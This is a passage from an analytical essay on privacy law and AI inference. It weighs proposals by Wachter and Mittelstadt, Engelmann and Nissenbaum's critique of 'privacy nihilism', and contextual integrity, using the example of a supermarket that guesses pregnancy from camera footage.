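2. why the inference is acceptable and relevant for its purpose;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The supermarket would struggle with all three. It recorded the footage to prevent theft, and customers who need food can't avoid the cameras. Pregnancy is relevant to selling nappies, but that doesn't make looking for it acceptable. The software is also wrong about most of the women it flags.

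The organisation would also have to disclose whether it relies on proxies for sensitive attributes or on surprising connections, such as judging creditworthiness by how someone clicks. Wachter and Mittelstadt found a precedent in a former German law on credit scoring, which required lenders to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data and forbade them to base a score on a person's address alone.

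People could challenge an inference after a company makes it. Wachter and Mittelstadt distinguish claims that someone can check, such as "Jessie is a homeowner", from predictions, such as "Jade will default on a loan in the next five years". If the claim about Jessie is wrong, she can prove it, and the company will usually want to correct its records. Jade can only supply more information and try to persuade the company, which would remain free to keep its assessment.

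Pregnancy is more like owning a home, since a customer can usually prove whether she is pregnant. But to challenge the label, she would have to know about it and tell the supermarket something even more private than what it had guessed, perhaps that she has had a miscarriage. Cofone (2026), in *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, discusses a similar weakness in rights to opt out of data brokers' records or have them deleted. These rights make individuals responsible for a problem they have no practical way to solve. The duty to justify inferences in advance avoids this, so it is the more valuable half of Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal.

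A more serious objection is that a reasonableness test could legitimise accurate but intrusive inferences. Suppose the supermarket buys a better model, and 99% of the women it flags are pregnant. The software would now pass the reliability test but expose more pregnancies.

Wachter and Mittelstadt reply that an inference must also be acceptable, which they judge by whether the damage to privacy or reputation is proportionate to the expected benefit. A more accurate guess about pregnancy does more damage to privacy, and selling nappies is a weak reason to cause that damage. They add that companies should not make this assessment alone, and that a practice isn't justified just because people have come to expect it.

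Their article is less clear about who would decide. It calls for a dialogue with individuals and society, and suggests that companies justify themselves to "regulators or data subjects". Because reliability comes with a percentage and acceptability doesn't, a busy regulator might give reliability too much weight and approve the 99% model more readily than the one that was usually wrong.

### Can AI infer everything from everything?

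These proposals all assume that AI can infer a great deal. In 2016 the legal scholars Paul Ohm and Scott Peppet asked what would happen if "every fact about an individual reveals every other fact about that individual". Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) that other scholars have accepted something like this too readily. They use "privacy nihilism" to mean giving up data categories because AI can supposedly infer "everything from everything". Solove is among the scholars they cite.

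Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that many of the most dramatic inferences rest on weak science. Developers take a complicated construct, such as depression or political orientation, and force it to fit data that represent it poorly or have nothing to do with it. They call this "conceptual overfitting". A high score doesn't show that such a model has inferred the construct, so a collection of high scores is not a good reason to stop distinguishing between types of data.

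A model is conceptually overfitted when the name given to its output implies more than the data can support. Such a model may still do well on new data of the same kind, whereas a model that is overfitted in the ordinary sense does badly on new data because it has learned peculiarities of its training data.

The problem can begin with data collection. Engelmann and Nissenbaum compare developers to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there. Social media profiles, for example, are easy to collect. A developer might use the profiles of people who state their politics to train a model that predicts politics from everything else in a profile, and then apply the model to people who don't state theirs. The developer never has to explain what this information has to do with politics.

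The next stage is establishing the ground truth, for which annotation companies may ask workers to sort pictures of people into racial categories that the client has chosen. If the workers disagree, the company usually keeps the majority's answer, so the model is trained as if each picture had one correct label. Engelmann and Nissenbaum contrast this with AlphaFold, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. It was trained on a public collection that more than 50,000 structural biologists had contributed to since 1971. AlphaFold was a major scientific success for AI, and it depended on decades of careful work on what the labels meant.

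A questionnaire can also provide a convenient ground truth. For their 2017 study *Instagram Photos Reveal Predictive Markers of Depression*, Andrew Reece and Christopher Danforth paid online workers to fill in an established depression questionnaire and share their Instagram pictures. They used the answers to label each worker as depressed or healthy, and trained a model to connect these labels with the colours of the pictures. They suggested that the results could lead to new ways of screening for mental illness.

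Engelmann and Nissenbaum object that a questionnaire is only part of a diagnosis. Doctors also interview patients, examine them and ask about their medical history. The model therefore learned which colours went with a certain questionnaire result, and calling that result "depression" skips most of what a doctor would check. This objection is strong against using the model for diagnosis but weaker against using it for screening, where a doctor would examine the people it flagged. An insurer might not care whether the result amounts to depression, because it could profit from the colours if they predicted which customers would claim for treatment.

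Some systems base one inference on another, which Engelmann and Nissenbaum call "proxy hopping". In a 2016 study, researchers used a phone's motion sensor to infer how someone was moving, then inferred their emotional state from the movement. Each step needs its own ground truth and adds errors. If the first step were right 90% of the time and the second 70%, and their errors were independent, both would be right only 63% of the time.

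The last stage is evaluation, where developers report an accuracy score and treat higher as better. Engelmann and Nissenbaum ask how high is high enough and admit that they don't know. They give the example of a model that predicts political orientation from the shape of the face with 72% accuracy, and cite Kosinski's laboratory study. But the 72% is an AUC from his earlier study of everyday photographs, and the equivalent figure from the laboratory study was only about 0.63. The mistake supports their warning that people can keep relying on scores after they stop asking what the scores measure.

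The supermarket could repeat these errors at every stage. It could use its footage because it already has it, pay annotators to label the women who look pregnant, and then test the model against those labels. The model would learn to detect women who look pregnant to annotators, and would flag some women for their weight or their coats. It would miss most early pregnancies, which Target most wanted to find because those women had not yet started buying baby products. If the model first inferred from a woman's walk that she was tired, and then from her tiredness that she was pregnant, it would also be proxy hopping.

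### Accurate predictions and harmful guesses

The supermarket could fix much of this by linking the footage to loyalty cards and checking which customers bought nappies several months later. Those purchase records would be a much better ground truth than annotators' guesses. Conceptual overfitting is a criticism of how people build particular models, so it offers little protection against a company that builds one carefully.

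It also does not explain away the prediction of race from X-rays, which had a good ground truth and worked across American hospitals, although nobody had a theory of why it should. Engelmann and Nissenbaum could object that the networks only predict how patients describe themselves, but that would be enough for an insurer that wanted to know a patient's ethnicity.

They accept that AI creates "unprecedented challenges" for privacy law, especially for rules that depend on dividing sensitive from ordinary data. They argue only that these challenges don't justify discarding data types altogether.

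A baseless inference can also hurt people. If a manager recognises a job applicant among the customers flagged as pregnant and quietly rejects her, she loses the job whether or not the software works. Engelmann and Nissenbaum warn that poorly grounded models lead to discrimination, but they object that scholars who believe the developers' claims end up weakening privacy law on the basis of bad evidence.

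This is a fair warning, but Solove's argument works even if AI can't infer everything from everything, as long as enough ordinary data support good enough inferences to make the boundary unusable. Neither side has shown how often ordinary data support such inferences. The 327 studies Solove cites vary in soundness, and Engelmann and Nissenbaum criticise a handful of examples without estimating how many others have the same faults.

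### Contextual integrity

Engelmann and Nissenbaum would keep data types but stop relying on them alone. Their remedy is contextual integrity, a theory Nissenbaum has developed since 2004, which defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information. Social contexts such as healthcare, education and commerce each have their own purposes, values and norms about who may tell what to whom. A patient can tell a doctor about a pregnancy without any loss of privacy, but it would be inappropriate for the doctor to tell the patient's employer.

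Contextual integrity requires five parameters to describe a flow of information: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the data type and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves. The table applies them to the supermarket.

| Parameter | Preventing theft | Guessing pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The customer | The customer |
| Sender | The customer, by walking past the camera | Unclear |
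| Recipient | Security staff | The marketing department |
| Data type | Her appearance and movements | Pregnancy |
| Transmission principle | With notice, to prevent theft | Without her knowledge, to increase sales |

Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that even a common norm is legitimate only if it supports the purposes and values of its context. They cite HIPAA, the American health privacy law, as proof that legislators can regulate more than the type of data, because it specifies who may receive health information and what they may do with it.

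The theory explains why data type still matters. Suppose the supermarket's model flagged left-handed customers and printed vouchers for left-handed scissors. The subject, recipient and transmission principle would be the same as for pregnancy, but far fewer people would object. Solove could agree, since he claims that lawmakers can't regulate by looking *solely* at the data, and any sensible assessment of harm would treat pregnancy as riskier than left-handedness. In practice the two positions are closer than the phrase "privacy nihilism" suggests.

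Contextual integrity is harder to apply to inferences than to disclosures, which is why the table has an entry marked "unclear". The customer sent the supermarket only her image, and the company's model inferred from it that she was pregnant. Engelmann and Nissenbaum admit that appropriate flows of information can lead to inappropriate ones through inference. They propose restricting how the recipient uses the information, for example by letting the supermarket use the footage only for security. But the GDPR already limits the purposes for which organisations may use data, and Wachter and Mittelstadt report that these limits have been ineffective because companies describe their purposes vaguely.

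A shop's norms are also less settled than a surgery's. An assistant who notices that a customer is pregnant and offers her a chair is being kind. Customers don't expect a camera to check every woman who comes in for signs of pregnancy, but the supermarket could argue that vouchers serve the ordinary purposes of commerce. Engelmann and Nissenbaum acknowledge that some flows have no established norm, and that a full account of how to regulate with the five parameters would need more detail than their article gives.

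*AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026), a student essay that draws on contextual integrity, proposes that companies audit what their models can infer. A general vision-language model will guess whether a customer is pregnant unless it refuses, so an audit of the model alone wouldn't distinguish its use in a supermarket from its use in a maternity clinic. The audit could still help with the factual dispute between Solove and his critics if the auditors compared the model's guesses with what the women themselves reported, but several hundred customers would have to agree to tell the auditors whether they were pregnant.
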